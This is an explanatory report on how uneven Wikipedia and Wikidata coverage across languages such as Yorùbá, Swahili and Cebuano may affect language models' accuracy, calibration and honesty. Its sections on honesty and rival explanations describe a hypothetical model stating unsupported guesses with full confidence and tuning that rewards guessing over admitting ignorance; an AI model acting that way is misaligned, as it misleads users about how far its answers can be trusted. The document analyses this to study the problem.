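# Wikipedia and Wikidata coverage across languages and its effect on how honest language models are

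## What Wikipedia and Wikidata supply to language models, and what honesty means here

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write in more than 300 languages. Its sister project, Wikidata, is a shared database of facts that many Wikipedia articles draw on. Large language models are the systems that run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train these models on Wikipedia and Wikidata, give them access to both when they answer questions, and grade them with answer keys taken from both. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (Kronk, 2026) refers to an analysis of over 5,000 prompts in which those three chatbots cited or paraphrased Wikipedia on 58% of definitional and factual questions.

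Both projects hold much more in some languages than in others. The English Wikipedia has about 7.3 million articles, while the Yorùbá Wikipedia has about 41,000. Some 50 million people speak Yorùbá, mostly in southwestern Nigeria and in neighbouring Benin and Togo. This gap in coverage may make a model less accurate in Yorùbá, and it may also make the model worse at indicating when it lacks the information to answer. Evidence for one of these effects does not establish the other.

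### One entry, in English and in Yorùbá

A language edition is a separate Wikipedia written in one language. The Yorùbá edition has its own editors, who choose their own subjects, and is not a translation of the English one. Its article on a town may be longer or shorter than the English article, or may contradict it. Article counts give only a rough idea of what an edition contains. greenman.co.za's *African Language Wikipedias* (2025) warns that bots have filled some editions and that editors elsewhere have prioritized the number of articles over their detail. Its table shows that 30 people made five or more edits to the Yorùbá edition in June 2025.

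Unlike Wikipedia, Wikidata is a single database shared by all languages. Each thing it covers has one numbered item. The English novelist Douglas Adams, for example, is Q42. An item's name in a given language is called its label, and his English label is "Douglas Adams". The documentation of qwikidata, a software library for reading the database, also shows an English description, "author and humorist", and several aliases, such as "Douglas N. Adams". The Dutch description, "Engelse schrijver (1952-2001)", is a separate piece of text with different content. Descriptions matter because a label alone cannot distinguish people with the same name. Wiki Education's *a wikidata item* lists a British painter, an American engineer and an American cricketer who are also called Douglas Adams.

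Statements contain the facts. Library Carpentry's training material defines a statement as an item joined to a property and a value, with optional references and qualifiers. The statement that Adams was a writer is recorded without words, as Q42 (Adams), P106 ("occupation") and Q36180 ("writer"). Finally, sitelinks lead from the item to the article on the same subject in each language edition that has one. For Adams, the sample output in *App Wikidata Print 0.03.readme* includes links to the Bengali and Turkish Wikipedias.

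Suppose, hypothetically, that editors have built up an item like Q42 in English but nobody has touched it in Yorùbá. The item's statements are still there, but to say in Yorùbá that this man was a writer, a program needs Yorùbá labels for the man, for "occupation" and for "writer", and somebody has to supply each one. Nwachukwu, Meroño-Peñuela and Brandão (2026), in *SQuIREL*, a method for measuring how richly Wikidata describes an entity, define the label as a partial function of item and language, which allows for the many pairs that have no label. Without a sitelink to the Yorùbá edition, a program also can't reach a Yorùbá article from the item. For people, at least, such gaps are common outside the big languages: Kronk found Swahili labels on 5.1% of the humans in Wikidata, against 100% for English.

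These gaps can be hard to see because software may show a label from elsewhere when a language's own field is empty. A development task on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikimedia's programmers plan their work, describes falling back to a shared default label and then to English. A filled field may also hold copied English. *Toward More Meaningful Resources for Lower-resourced Languages* (Lignos, Holley and colleagues, 2022) reports that of 25,222 labels in Inuktitut, a language of the Canadian Arctic, 97% were identical to the English label and only 429 were in Inuktitut's own syllabic script. Copying would usually be a mistake for the name of a tool or a disease, but it is less of a worry for a personal name such as Douglas Adams in Yorùbá, which uses the Latin alphabet.

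An item can also have little recorded about it in any language. Nwachukwu and colleagues compared oil paintings from Brazil and France and classed 48% of the Brazilian ones as low-richness stubs, but none of the French ones. The same facts are missing whether someone asks about one of those Brazilian paintings in English or in Yorùbá. So "thin coverage" can mean that little is recorded about a thing or that little is recorded in a language, and either can occur without the other.

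### Four routes from the encyclopedia to the model

Coverage can affect a model's answers, or the score those answers get, in four ways.

The most familiar use of Wikipedia is in pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. A Yorùbá article gives the model both a fact and a way to say it in Yorùbá. If the article does not exist, the model may still learn the fact from the English article and use it when answering in Yorùbá, which researchers call cross-lingual transfer. If transfer worked perfectly, gaps in the Yorùbá edition would matter only for facts that no other language records. Even when an article exists, the model may still answer incorrectly. *FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models make false claims about well-established facts even in areas their training text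 covers.

Developers can also train a model on thousands or millions of questions and answers made from the graph. For example, a statement giving Adams's year of birth becomes a question with the answer "1952". Wikidata suits this because its statements aren't written in any particular language, so one statement can yield a training example in every language that has the labels. FactNet, a resource of the kind such training needs, links 1.7 billion Wikidata statements to 3.01 billion pointers to places in 316 Wikipedia editions where the facts appear, whether in a sentence, a table cell, or a field of the infobox (the summary panel beside an article). But a language without labels or articles is left out of the training data, so training may further strengthen the languages that were already strong.

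Retrieval brings in coverage after training, when a search system fetches documents in response to a question and the model uses them to answer. This is one form of grounding, which means tying what a model says to a source that supports it. Shen and colleagues distinguish knowing a fact from being able to ground it, since a model may produce the right year without a passage to support it. Their pipeline, FactNet, looks for evidence only on the subject's own page, which it normally reaches through the sitelink. Where that page existed, FactNet found at least one supporting passage at a rate of 0.79 in high-resource languages, those with plenty of digital text, and 0.36 in low-resource ones. Part of this gap comes from the pipeline itself. Shen and colleagues estimate that their matching misses 17% of the evidence in the best-supplied group of languages and 36% in the worst-supplied, so the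 real difference between editions is smaller than the raw figures suggest. A retrieval system can instead give the model an English article, but whether that helps depends on whether the model can carry the answer across into the language of the question.

Uneven coverage also affects the tests used to evaluate models. Researchers who want thousands of factual questions with known answers often take them from Wikidata or Wikipedia, and Shen and colleagues publish a set of tests built from FactNet, with controls against leakage between training and test material. A fact that nobody has recorded cannot become a question, so these tests favour well-covered topics, and a model may look better than it would on the questions speakers of the language actually ask. Wrong or outdated statements make a model look worse, because the test marks correct answers as errors. Lignos and colleagues describe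 a problem specific to multilingual work. If the answers labelled "Inuktitut" are really English strings, a model can score well by leaving English text unchanged. Uneven coverage can thus distort the measured gap between languages in either direction, even for a model never trained on Wikipedia.

### Factuality, calibration and honesty

Suppose two models answer the same ten questions in Yorùbá, and each gets three right. Model A gives all ten answers without expressing doubt. Model B does the same for its three correct answers, but for each of the other seven it writes that it does not know and offers a guess, which is wrong.

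Factuality is the share of a model's factual claims that are true. A and B tie at 30% if the flagged guesses count as claims, but B scores 100% (three out of three) if they don't. Published studies differ on such counting rules, so a percentage for "hallucination" (a false or unsupported claim presented as fact) means little unless the rule is given.

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. If A's tone amounts to 95% confidence on every question and it is right 30% of the time, it is overconfident by 65 points. B is close to calibrated, since it is sure when it is right and unsure when it is wrong. A third model that also got three right and attached "I am 30% sure" to every answer would be perfectly calibrated, but the person asking would not know which three answers to trust. That model lacks discrimination, because its confidence does not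 rank the right answers above the wrong ones.

Here, a model is honest when its claims, and the confidence it shows in them, match what it has grounds for. This includes saying when it does not know. A and B know equally much, but B does well on this measure and A does badly. Caution alone does not make a model honest, because a model that declined all ten questions would make no false claims but would understate its grounds on three of them.

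Honesty differs from calibration when the confidence a researcher can measure inside a model does not match the confidence its words express. Suppose A had assigned a low probability to each of its seven wrong answers but stated them all without any sign of doubt. A might be well calibrated by the internal measure, but it would not have been honest with the user. If the internal probabilities were high as well, rewording the answers would not fix the problem, because the internal confidence would itself be wrong.

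None of this makes A a deceiver. Suppose a model gives the wrong founding date for a Yorùbá town. It may be repeating an error from the only article about the town in its training data, which would be an honest mistake because the model had grounds for the date, though bad ones. Or its training data may have contained nothing about the town, and it confidently produced a plausible date. That is a failure of honesty as defined above, because nothing supported the confidence, but the model was not withholding a true answer. To call it deception, we would need evidence that the model had the right date available, or at least did not treat the wrong one as true, and gave the wrong one in order to mislead. A gap in an encyclopedia can easily lead to the first two cases, but it is hard to see how it could produce deception by itself, and a wrong answer in Yorùbá is not evidence of deception, however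 confident it is.

### The causal claim and its rivals

Thin coverage makes a model less honest only if it lowers the model's accuracy and the model's confidence doesn't fall to match. An accuracy gap between languages, however large, shows only the first of these. Suppose a model is right on 80% of questions in English, with 85% confidence, and on 30% of the same questions in Yorùbá. If its confidence in Yorùbá drops to 35%, the model is less useful to Yorùbá speakers but as well calibrated as it is in English. If its confidence stays at 85%, it exceeds accuracy by 55 points, compared with 5 in English, and the model also misleads Yorùbá speakers about how often it is right.

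There are at least three other explanations for the same pattern, and each would make the encyclopedia less important than it looks.

Models may do worse in a language with a small Wikipedia because the language has little text of any kind. *AfrIFact* (2026), a fact-checking dataset for African languages, lists 239 megabytes of Yorùbá and 2,400 of Swahili in MADLAD, a large collection of web text. The Swahili Wikipedia is also more than three times as large as the Yorùbá one, so if models do better in Swahili, either difference could be the reason. Comparing Swahili with Hausa is more informative. Hausa has nearly as many Wikipedia articles, about 122,000 to Swahili's 140,000, but *AfrIFact* lists only 630 megabytes of web text for it. If Wikipedia coverage is what matters, models should do about as well in Hausa as in Swahili, and if the total amount of text is what matters, they should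 do worse in Hausa. Even this comparison is imperfect, because article counts are a poor measure of content.

A model may also answer wrongly in Yorùbá because its ability in the language is weak. It may have learned the fact and be able to give it in English, yet misread the question or garble the answer in Yorùbá. More Yorùbá articles might help with this too, but as training text in the language rather than as a source of facts, and other decent Yorùbá prose might work as well. Asking the same question in both languages helps distinguish the two causes, because a model that fails in both probably lacks the fact.

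The last rival explanation concerns the model's confidence rather than its accuracy. After pretraining, developers tune a model by rewarding some answers over others. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. A guess with a 30% chance of being right then earns 0.3 points on average, so guessing scores better than admitting ignorance, as it does whenever the guess has any chance of being right. To reverse this for the 30% guess, the developer would have to deduct more than about 0.43 points for a wrong answer, so that the expected loss (0.7 times the penalty) exceeds the expected gain of 0.3. A model tuned without such a penalty could learn to sound sure in every language, whatever Wikipedia contains. But this explanation only partly competes with the one based on Wikipedia coverage. If tuning makes the model sound equally confident in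 every language, anything that lowers its accuracy in Yorùbá also widens the gap between its confidence and its accuracy there. Thin coverage could therefore make the model more overconfident in Yorùbá, even if the confident tone itself comes from tuning.

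## How much Wikidata and Wikipedia hold in each language

Article counts are the usual measure of how well Wikipedia covers a language. Wikimedia, which hosts Wikipedia and Wikidata, publishes them for every edition, along with the number of active users (registered users who did something on the site in the past 30 days). The table gives both figures for ten of the 348 editions that were active in December 2026. The two right-hand columns cover Wikidata and come from Kronk, who downloaded records for 6,505,428 people on 6 August 2026 and calculated what share had a label and a description in various languages. A dash means Kronk gives no figure.

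| Language | Wikipedia articles | Active users | People with a Wikidata label | People with a Wikidata description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7,274,229 | 252,465 | 100% | 88.1% |
| Cebuano | 6,116,383 | 203 | – | – |
| German | 3,170,005 | 33,262 | 68.2% | 44.5% |
| French | 2,792,946 | 35,312 | 62.5% | 39.2% |
| Spanish | 2,154,378 | 36,152 | 54.1% | – |
| Chinese | 1,569,307 | 12,952 | 41.5% | 19.8% |
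| Hindi | 172,538 | 818 | 18.2% | 8.4% |
| Swahili | 140,354 | 220 | 5.1% | 1.8% |
| Hausa | 122,404 | 273 | – | – |
| Yorùbá | 41,392 | 69 | – | – |

Coverage has little to do with the number of speakers. Hindi has more than 300 million native speakers, but the Polish Wikipedia, with 1.7 million articles, is ten times the size of the Hindi one. The gap between two languages can also differ between Wikipedia and Wikidata. Swahili has about four-fifths as many Wikipedia articles as Hindi, but little more than a quarter as many Wikidata labels for people.

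### Articles, stubs and text

The Wikipedia in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, has the second-highest article count of any edition, but its 203 active users amount to one for every 30,000 articles, compared with one for every 29 articles in the English edition. The edition in Waray, another Philippine language, has 1.27 million articles and 64 active users. A program called Lsjbot wrote most of the Cebuano articles, many of which are a few sentences about a species or a place. A model may learn something from such stubs, but far less than from the same number of long English articles.

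Counting sentences and citations gives a better idea of how much an edition holds than counting articles. *MegaWika 2* (2025) collects articles from 50 Wikipedia editions and the sources they cite. English accounts for 13% of the articles (10 million of 77 million), but about 23% of the sentences (228 million of roughly a billion) and 31% of the citations (74 million of 237 million). English articles therefore average about 23 sentences and 7 citations, while articles in the other 49 languages average about 11 or 12 sentences and between 2 and 3 citations.

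These averages are rough. The English total is well above Wikimedia's own, so the collection presumably includes pages that Wikimedia doesn't count as articles. Its compilers also chose the 50 languages partly for the size of their Wikipedias, which leaves out most of the small editions. The difference in citations still matters for grounding, because someone checking a claim in a smaller edition will less often find a source.

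### Names and descriptions in Wikidata

In Kronk's data on people, descriptions are scarcer than labels in every language with figures for both, and aliases are scarcer still: 42.3% of people have one in English, 18.4% in German and 8.2% in Chinese. (The paper's abstract gives 18.2% as the coverage of non-English descriptions, but the body reports no such figure. There, 18.2% is the share of people with a Hindi label.)

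The 100% figure for English labels is suspicious. Wikidata doesn't require an English label, and an editor can create an item with only a Japanese name, so it would be surprising if all 6.5 million people had one. The query may have selected only people with English labels, which would have excluded everyone else from the count. Kronk's paper describes the query but doesn't print it, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

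Requiring an English label would affect the figures for other languages too. Suppose Wikidata had entries for 100 people, 90 of them with English labels, and 5 of those 90 also had Swahili labels. A query that required an English label would put English at 100% and Swahili at 5.6%. The true figures would be 90% for English and anything from 5% to 15% for Swahili, depending on how many of the other ten people had Swahili labels. This error always overstates English coverage, but it could raise or lower another language's figure. It could hardly explain a gap as large as the one between English and Swahili, though.

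Nwachukwu and colleagues measure how accessible a Wikidata item is in a language by giving its label a weight of 0.6, its description 0.3 and its aliases 0.1. An item without a label scores zero because, they argue, nobody can reach an item in a language in which it has no name. If we apply these weights to Kronk's averages, and give full marks for any description or alias, Wikidata's items about people score about 0.91 in English and 0.56 in German. In Swahili they score at most 0.04, even if every person with a Swahili label also has a Swahili alias. Other weights would be reasonable, but none would bring Swahili's score near German's.

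Nwachukwu and colleagues compare only languages with at least one label in the set of items they study. They therefore leave out any language with no labels in that set instead of giving it a score of zero.

The pattern for medical concepts is different from the pattern for people. *BioELX* (2026), a system that links medical terms in text to a standard vocabulary, reports that 7.13% of the vocabulary's 3.4 million concepts have an alias in Wikidata in English, 6.09% in Dutch and 3.12% in Spanish. Dutch is close to English and well ahead of Spanish, which has many times more speakers. The larger shortage affects all three languages, because 84% of the concepts have no linked Wikidata item, and translating more labels would not help with those.

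Coverage also varies with an item's popularity. *Increasing Coverage and Precision of Textual Information in Multilingual Knowledge Graphs* (Conia, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared nine other languages with English, using Wikidata items whose Wikipedia pages had at least 100 views between May 2022 and April 2023. Even among the most-viewed tenth of items, German, Spanish and French had clear gaps in names and descriptions. Among the least-viewed items, fewer than 15% had a name in Japanese or Chinese. Kronk's 41.5% for Chinese covers only people, chosen in a different way, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show that coverage has grown.

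The same study shows that a filled field may hold the wrong name. For each of ten languages, including English, Conia and colleagues sampled 1,000 items from the 10% that readers of that language viewed most. Human graders then spent more than 2,500 hours checking the names. They judged 4,663 (20%) of the 23,495 names that Wikidata gave for these items to be incorrect. The rate was about 10% in English and 32% in Chinese. In Spanish, Wikidata listed the French footballer Olivier Giroud as "Oliver Giroud". Editors may have fixed many of these errors since 2023. But the sample consisted of popular items, which presumably get the most attention, so the names of obscure items are probably no more accurate.

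### Wikidata compared with other databases

*In Data or Invisible* (Mbengue, 2026) tests whether the number of knowledge graph entries with a name in a given language follows the number of Wikipedia articles in that language. If it does, researchers could use either count to rank languages. Mbengue plotted the two counts against each other for three multilingual knowledge graphs, which are databases of things and the relations between them.

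DBpedia's coverage of a language rises almost in a straight line with the language's Wikipedia article count (on logarithmic scales), as one would expect of a database extracted from Wikipedia's infoboxes. BabelNet, which combines Wikipedia with a dictionary-like database called WordNet, covers languages more evenly. Wikidata is the most irregular of the three. Some languages have far more labels than their article counts would suggest and others far fewer, which Mbengue attributes to how much effort each community of editors has made. Most of the world's written languages have little or nothing in any of the three databases.

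Mbengue also grouped languages by coverage and compared the groups with other researchers' older classification, which was based on annotated text and Wikipedia articles. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means unrelated ones, DBpedia scored 0.63, BabelNet 0.60 and Wikidata 0.56. These are preliminary results from a doctoral project, and the differences between the scores are small. Wikidata's irregular coverage could still be useful, because languages with many labels but few articles, or the reverse, would help researchers work out which kind of coverage affects a model.

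### Matching Wikidata's facts to Wikipedia's text

These counts don't show whether an article contains a particular fact. FactNet, a resource by Shen and colleagues, comes closer by linking Wikidata's statements to passages in Wikipedia. It uses copies of both projects dated 1 November 2025.

To look in Turkish Wikipedia for the statement that Douglas Adams was born in Cambridge, FactNet first follows the sitelink from Adams's Wikidata item to his Turkish article. If an item has no sitelink, the program can try the title, but it accepts a page only when exactly one matches. It then breaks the article into sentences, infobox fields and table cells, and searches these for the value, Cambridge. For 70 languages it splits the sentences with Stanza, a standard language-processing tool, and for the other 246 it relies mostly on punctuation.

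When a value has its own Wikidata item, as Cambridge does, the program looks in the text for a link to the Turkish article on Cambridge, which is connected to the same item. For a date or a quantity, it looks for the value in one of the formats the language uses. In infoboxes, it uses a list that pairs each edition's field names with Wikidata's properties. Shen and colleagues allow no approximate matches, so that every match is reproducible.

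A match shows that the value is on the page, but not that the page states the fact. Adams also studied at Cambridge, so a link to the city in a sentence about his education could be wrongly matched to his place of birth. Annotators therefore checked a sample of 4,200 matches, and the results imply that about 92% of all matches support the statement. Matches through links were the most reliable, at 97%, while the least reliable kind, which makes up a tenth of the total, reached 81%. Accuracy was roughly 88% in the smallest editions and 93% in the largest.

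Infoboxes supply 28% of the matches, but Shen and colleagues acknowledge that some infobox content comes from Wikidata, so a match there may only show that somebody copied the value across. FactNet would also miss the values that some infoboxes fetch from Wikidata when a reader opens the page, because those values aren't in the article's source text and FactNet doesn't run the templates that fetch them.

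The matches are very unevenly spread across languages. According to the paper's main text, the top five languages supply 63.4% of them, the top ten supply 76.1%, and the bottom 200 together supply 2.7%. However, a table in the appendix gives 43.9% for the top five and 17.6% for English. The two sets of figures can't both be right, but both show a lopsided distribution. Cebuano has six million articles but isn't among the ten languages with the most matches in the appendix table, which confirms that article counts can mean little.

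### How much of the gap comes from the matcher

Shen and colleagues group the editions by article count. The 71 editions with at least 100,000 articles are "high-resource", the 151 with fewer than 10,000 are "low-resource", and the other 94 form a middle group. By the December 2026 counts, Hausa would be in the high-resource group with German, although it has little text on the web. Yorùbá would be in the middle group. The match rates of 79% and 36% mentioned earlier are averages for the high-resource and low-resource groups, and the middle group averages 58%.

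Part of the 43-point gap between the top and bottom groups comes from facts that FactNet overlooks. Annotators searched the full pages in 500 cases where an article had readable text but FactNet had found no match. They found the fact in 24% of these cases (17% for the largest editions and 36% for the smallest). These are percentages of FactNet's failed searches, not of all facts.

Out of 100 facts in a large edition, FactNet matches 79 and misses 21. If 17% of those 21 are actually on the page, the true number is about 83. In a small edition, it matches 36 and misses 64. If 36% of those 64 are on the page, the true number is about 59. Counting these missed matches shrinks the gap between the large and small editions from 43 points to about 24, so they explain just under half of it.

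That is probably too generous to the small editions. The annotators sampled only articles with readable text, but FactNet couldn't extract any text in 18% of cases in the low-resource group, often because the article was little more than a stub. If we apply the correction only where there was text to search, the totals become about 82 and 53. The gap is then 29 points, which means missed matches explain about a third of the uncorrected gap. Most of the remaining 24 to 29 points presumably reflects facts that the smaller editions leave out. These figures are approximate because the correction is based on only 500 cases.

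In the low-resource group, 48% of failed matches involve missing or inadequate aliases. An article may use the local name for a foreign city, but if Wikidata doesn't list that name, the program doesn't recognize the name. Gaps in Wikidata therefore make Wikipedia's coverage look thinner than it is. Facts involving dates went unmatched especially often. Shen and colleagues report that 51% of them went unmatched in low-resource languages, compared with 22% in high-resource ones.

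### The effective number of languages

FactNet covers 316 languages, but some are represented much more than others. To account for this, Shen and colleagues also report an "effective" number of languages, which is the number of equally represented languages that would be as diverse as the actual mixture.

The calculation starts from Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread. If p is a language's share of the matches, the entropy H is the sum of −p × log₂(p) over all languages, and the effective number is 2 to the power of H. With four languages at 25% each, every language contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, so H is 2 and the effective number is 4. If one of the four has 97% and the others have 1% each, H falls to about 0.24 and the effective number to about 1.2, close to the value of 1 for a monolingual collection.

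We can calculate an upper limit on FactNet's entropy from the shares in the paper's main text. Entropy is highest when shares are equal, so we can assume that the languages within each group have equal shares.

| Group | Languages | Share of matches | Share per language | Contribution to H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top five | 5 | 63.4% | 12.68% | 1.89 |
| Next five | 5 | 12.7% | 2.54% | 0.67 |
| Middle | 106 | 21.2% | 0.20% | 1.90 |
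| Bottom | 200 | 2.7% | 0.0135% | 0.35 |
| Total | 316 | 100% | | 4.81 |

Two to the power of 4.81 is about 28. The languages within a group don't have equal shares, so the true figure must be lower, and Shen and colleagues report 18.7 to 20.4. That range is consistent with the 63.4% in their main text but fits badly with the 43.9% in the appendix. The appendix percentage would give a figure of at least 20 under the most extreme assumptions and could give one as high as 54, which is still a small fraction of 316.

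The effective number is not very sensitive to changes in the coverage of small languages. If all 200 languages in the bottom group disappeared, the ceiling would fall only from 28 to about 23. An improvement that made a great difference to speakers of one of those languages would barely change the number, so it is better suited to describing a training collection as a whole than to judging how well the collection serves any particular language.

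### What no edition records, and what only one does

A label is only a name, so adding more labels wouldn't supply missing facts. Wikidata has no place of birth for 64% of the people in Kronk's data and no citizenship for 62%.

These gaps may most affect people whose languages are also poorly covered. Western Europe and North America have 14% of the world's population but about 53% of the citizenship statements. FactNet has a similar bias. Among facts about subjects with a map location and at least one match in Wikipedia, Shen and colleagues count 5.0% for sub-Saharan Africa and 4.7% for Oceania, which has a small fraction of sub-Saharan Africa's population. A Swahili speaker who asks about a nearby town may therefore find that little is recorded about it and that little of that is in Swahili.

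People don't always use the Wikipedia edition in their own language. English is Nigeria's official language, and a Yorùbá speaker there who reads English can look things up in the English edition and may prefer to write for it. According to figures cited by Conia and colleagues, English is the primary language of 52% of Wikipedia's editors. The size of the Yorùbá edition therefore understates how much many Yorùbá speakers can read, though not how much is available to those who read only Yorùbá.

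A language model's training text comes from many Wikipedia editions. FactNet gives some idea of how often a model would have to transfer a fact from one language to another. After merging duplicate statements, Shen and colleagues count 1.55 billion distinct facts, of which 68% have a match in at least one language. Only 32% have matches in two or more languages, although 61% concern a subject with articles in two or more editions.

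Of the facts that FactNet finds in at least one language, it finds a little over half (36 of every 68) in only one. Some of these surely appear in a second Wikipedia edition where the program missed them, and others will be in other languages elsewhere on the web. For the rest, a model can answer in another language only through cross-lingual transfer.

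## How reliable the smaller editions are

When only one edition records a fact, a model that learns it from Wikipedia depends on that edition being right. An article may be partly in another language, or a program may have pasted the same sentence onto dozens of pages. Machine translation may have garbled the text, or the text may be fluent but false. Researchers have counted foreign text and repeated pages across nearly all of Wikipedia. They know far less about bad translations and false statements, because usually only a speaker of the language can spot them.

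### What cleaning removes

Developers routinely clean web pages before training models on them, and many treat Wikipedia as the standard of quality for other text. Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* by applying cleaning steps meant for the web to every edition except English. They reasoned that any text these steps removed was probably poor. The steps removed 29% of the articles but only 12% of the characters, because most of the removed articles were short.

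| Filter | What it removes | Share of articles | Share of characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Characters from writing systems the language doesn't officially use | 0.01% | 3.33% |
| Exact match | Articles with the same text as another article | 1% | 0.16% |
| MinHash | Articles nearly identical to another article | 28.33% | 8.18% |

Most of the foreign script was inside longer articles. The Assamese article on Alexander Fleming, for example, was mostly a copy of the English one. The script filter can't detect English in languages that use the Latin alphabet, such as Yorùbá. It also deletes some legitimate text, such as foreign names in their original spelling.

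Exact duplicates are rare overall, but removing them eliminated almost 60% of the Yorùbá edition's 33,819 articles. Many of these contained only the word *Ìtokasí* ("reference"). Some may also have an infobox that is lost in conversion to plain text, but a model trained on the plain text would learn nothing from them. In the edition in Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana, 48 pages about different places had identical text.

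MinHash is a fast way to estimate how much two articles overlap. If two articles contain 100 distinct snippets of text between them and share 86, their similarity is 0.86, just over the filter's cutoff of 0.85. The filter removed 80% of the Cebuano articles, 58% of the Vietnamese, 47% of the Swedish and 35% of the Dutch. It mostly removes articles written by bots. According to earlier estimates that Tatariya and colleagues use, bots wrote 99% of the Cebuano edition, 90% of the Waray and 68% of the Swedish. Across all editions, the share of articles written by bots and the share MinHash removed have a correlation of 0.63, where 1 is the maximum.

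A near-duplicate article can still be accurate. In Pangasinan, a language of the Philippines, the articles on three regions use the same sentences with different figures for population, households and area. A model learns little more Pangasinan from the second and third articles, but they may be the only sources of those figures in the language.

Tatariya and colleagues then sorted the editions into four tiers by how much text remained. Hausa is in Tier 1, the best, Swahili in Tier 2, Yorùbá in Tier 3 and Cebuano in Tier 4. Size is a poor guide to an edition's tier. Arabic, with over a million articles, is in Tier 2, while 113 editions in the least-resourced languages are in Tier 1. Tatariya and colleagues credit dedicated moderators for these high rankings, but some of the editions may be in Tier 1 simply because no bot has filled them. The paper is also inconsistent about Twi, a language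 of Ghana. Its text lists Twi among the poor editions, but its results table puts it in Tier 1.

A Tier 1 edition could still be full of bad translations. If someone pasted a different machine-translated article onto every page of the Hausa edition, the text would pass all three filters because it would be in the right alphabet and contain few duplicates. Tatariya and colleagues cite smaller studies in which people who knew the languages read the text. One found that non-native speakers had apparently written much of the Yorùbá and Twi editions, leaving out the marks that distinguish one word from another. Another found that speakers of creole languages often couldn't understand sentences from their own Wikipedias.

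### Training on what is left

If the removed text was worthless, a model should do about as well without it. Tatariya and colleagues trained small models from scratch in 50 languages, once on the raw edition and once on the cleaned one, and tested how well each identified the topic of a sentence. For most languages, the two scores were within 0.05 of each other. The Cebuano score rose from 0.39 to 0.51 after cleaning. The score for Acehnese, an Indonesian language, fell from 0.27 to 0.15 because cleaning had removed 54% of that edition's roughly 13,000 articles and left too little to learn from.

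A third set of models, trained on random samples with as many articles as the cleaned editions, served as a control. These models did much worse, but that is weak evidence that cleaning picks the better articles, because the random samples may have differed in some other way. In Tier 1, cleaning removes so little that a random sample of the same size should contain nearly all of the articles, yet the random samples scored 0.51 on average, against 0.61 for the raw editions.

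A more common way to serve a small language is to take a model already trained on many languages and train it further on that one. Tatariya and colleagues did this with XLM-R, a widely used model from 2019. On a reading comprehension test with four possible answers, where guessing gives 0.25, training on raw Wikipedia left the average at 0.25 and training on cleaned Wikipedia raised it to 0.30. In a third experiment, they trained one model on the 100 largest editions together. Cleaning made almost no difference, and the average score on a logical inference test fell from 0.44 to 0.43.

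None of these tests requires a model to know a fact. They indicate that much of the removed text did little to help a model learn the language, but they don't show whether the removed or remaining articles were true. The models were also far smaller than current chatbots, and they classified text instead of writing it.

### How translation errors could feed on themselves

Machine translation could make these problems worse over time. Suppose a translation program lacks the word for "harbour" in a small language and makes one up. Someone who doesn't speak the language uses the program to write 30 articles about ports. A developer then collects the edition as training text for the next translation program. If the real word appears only ten times in the developer's other text, the invented word is three times as common, and the new program will probably use it. The next person to translate an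 article about a port gets the invented word again. The journalist Jacob Judah called this cycle a "doom spiral" in a 2025 article. In German, many thousands of correct uses would outnumber the errors in those 30 articles, so the danger is mainly to languages with little other text.

The evidence is much better for some steps of this loop than for others. People certainly fill small editions with machine translation. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025), an online discussion thread, reproduces the comment in which MF-W, a member of Wikimedia's Language Committee, accepted a proposal on 12 September 2025 to close that edition. About 60,000 people speak Greenlandic, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in twenty years. MF-W describes most of the articles as short or unintelligible, and blames experimental Greenlandic translation programs and, more recently, AI tools such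 as Google Translate. An administrator with academic expertise in the language had been deleting the nonsense. Eurac Research's *Greenland* gives a similar account but relies on a 2025 MIT report, so it isn't a separate investigation.

Developers do train on small editions. Tatariya and colleagues point out that multilingual BERT, an influential early language model, was apparently trained on the raw Cebuano, Swedish and Vietnamese editions. Developers also used Wikipedia text to train a program that sorts web pages by language, and many later training collections depend on that sorting. If such a program learns a language from garbled articles, it may pick garbled web pages and reject good ones, which would spread the damage beyond Wikipedia.

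The rest of the loop is inferred from how these systems work. The improvement in Cebuano after cleaning shows that bad text can hurt a model, but that text came from a bot filling in templates, and the test didn't involve translation. Neither Tatariya and colleagues nor the committee followed a particular error from a translated article into a model and back into a new article. Developers can also break the loop by cleaning the text, speakers by testing the translations, and editors by deleting bad articles, though Greenlandic had almost nobody to delete them.

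### The same subject in different editions

Two editions may both have a readable article on a subject, but the articles may not match. Suppose the English article gives the founding year of an imaginary Yorùbá town as 1829. If the Yorùbá article gives 1850, the two contradict each other, and at least one is wrong. If the Yorùbá article gives no year, it omits the fact. If both give 1829 but one describes the founders as refugees and the other as soldiers, the difference may be one of framing, since the founders could have been both. A test with a single correct answer would catch a model that repeated the wrong year, but it would probably miss the difference in framing.

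Chen (2026), in *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion*, compared how 20 editions frame 150 concepts. A program converted the opening section of each article into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and Chen calculated the distance between the lists for each pair of languages. These raw distances are misleading because the program handles some pairs of languages better than others, so Chen used 30 of the concepts, such as chemical elements, colours and animals, to set a baseline for each pair. The baseline was 0.107 for Persian and Indonesian and 0.389 for Hindi and Chinese. A raw distance of 0.40 between the Hindi and Chinese articles on pilgrimage would be only 0.011 above the baseline, while a distance of 0.20 between the Persian and Indonesian ones would be 0.093 above it.

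Articles on religion differed most, at 0.034 above the baseline on average, and articles on science and technology differed least, at 0.024 below it. Politics as a whole was close to the baseline, but "censorship" was far above it and "democracy" far below. Two other programs also ranked religion first and science last, but their results didn't put religion clearly above the baseline. Chen didn't compare the distances with human judgments, and acknowledges that they can't distinguish a real disagreement from a difference of emphasis. Most contradictions would probably have little effect on the distances too, because changing 1829 to 1850 in a long paragraph hardly changes its overall meaning.

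Other researchers have looked for omissions and contradictions directly. In a 2024 study described by Chen, Samir and colleagues broke about 2,700 biographies of LGBT people into separate facts and checked which appeared in the English, French and Russian editions. They found large gaps, and the Russian articles included a disproportionate number of facts that reflected badly on their subjects. An article can therefore mislead through its choice of facts even if all of them are true. In a 2025 study, Cappa and colleagues used Wikidata to match table entries across editions, which makes it possible to spot conflicting values.

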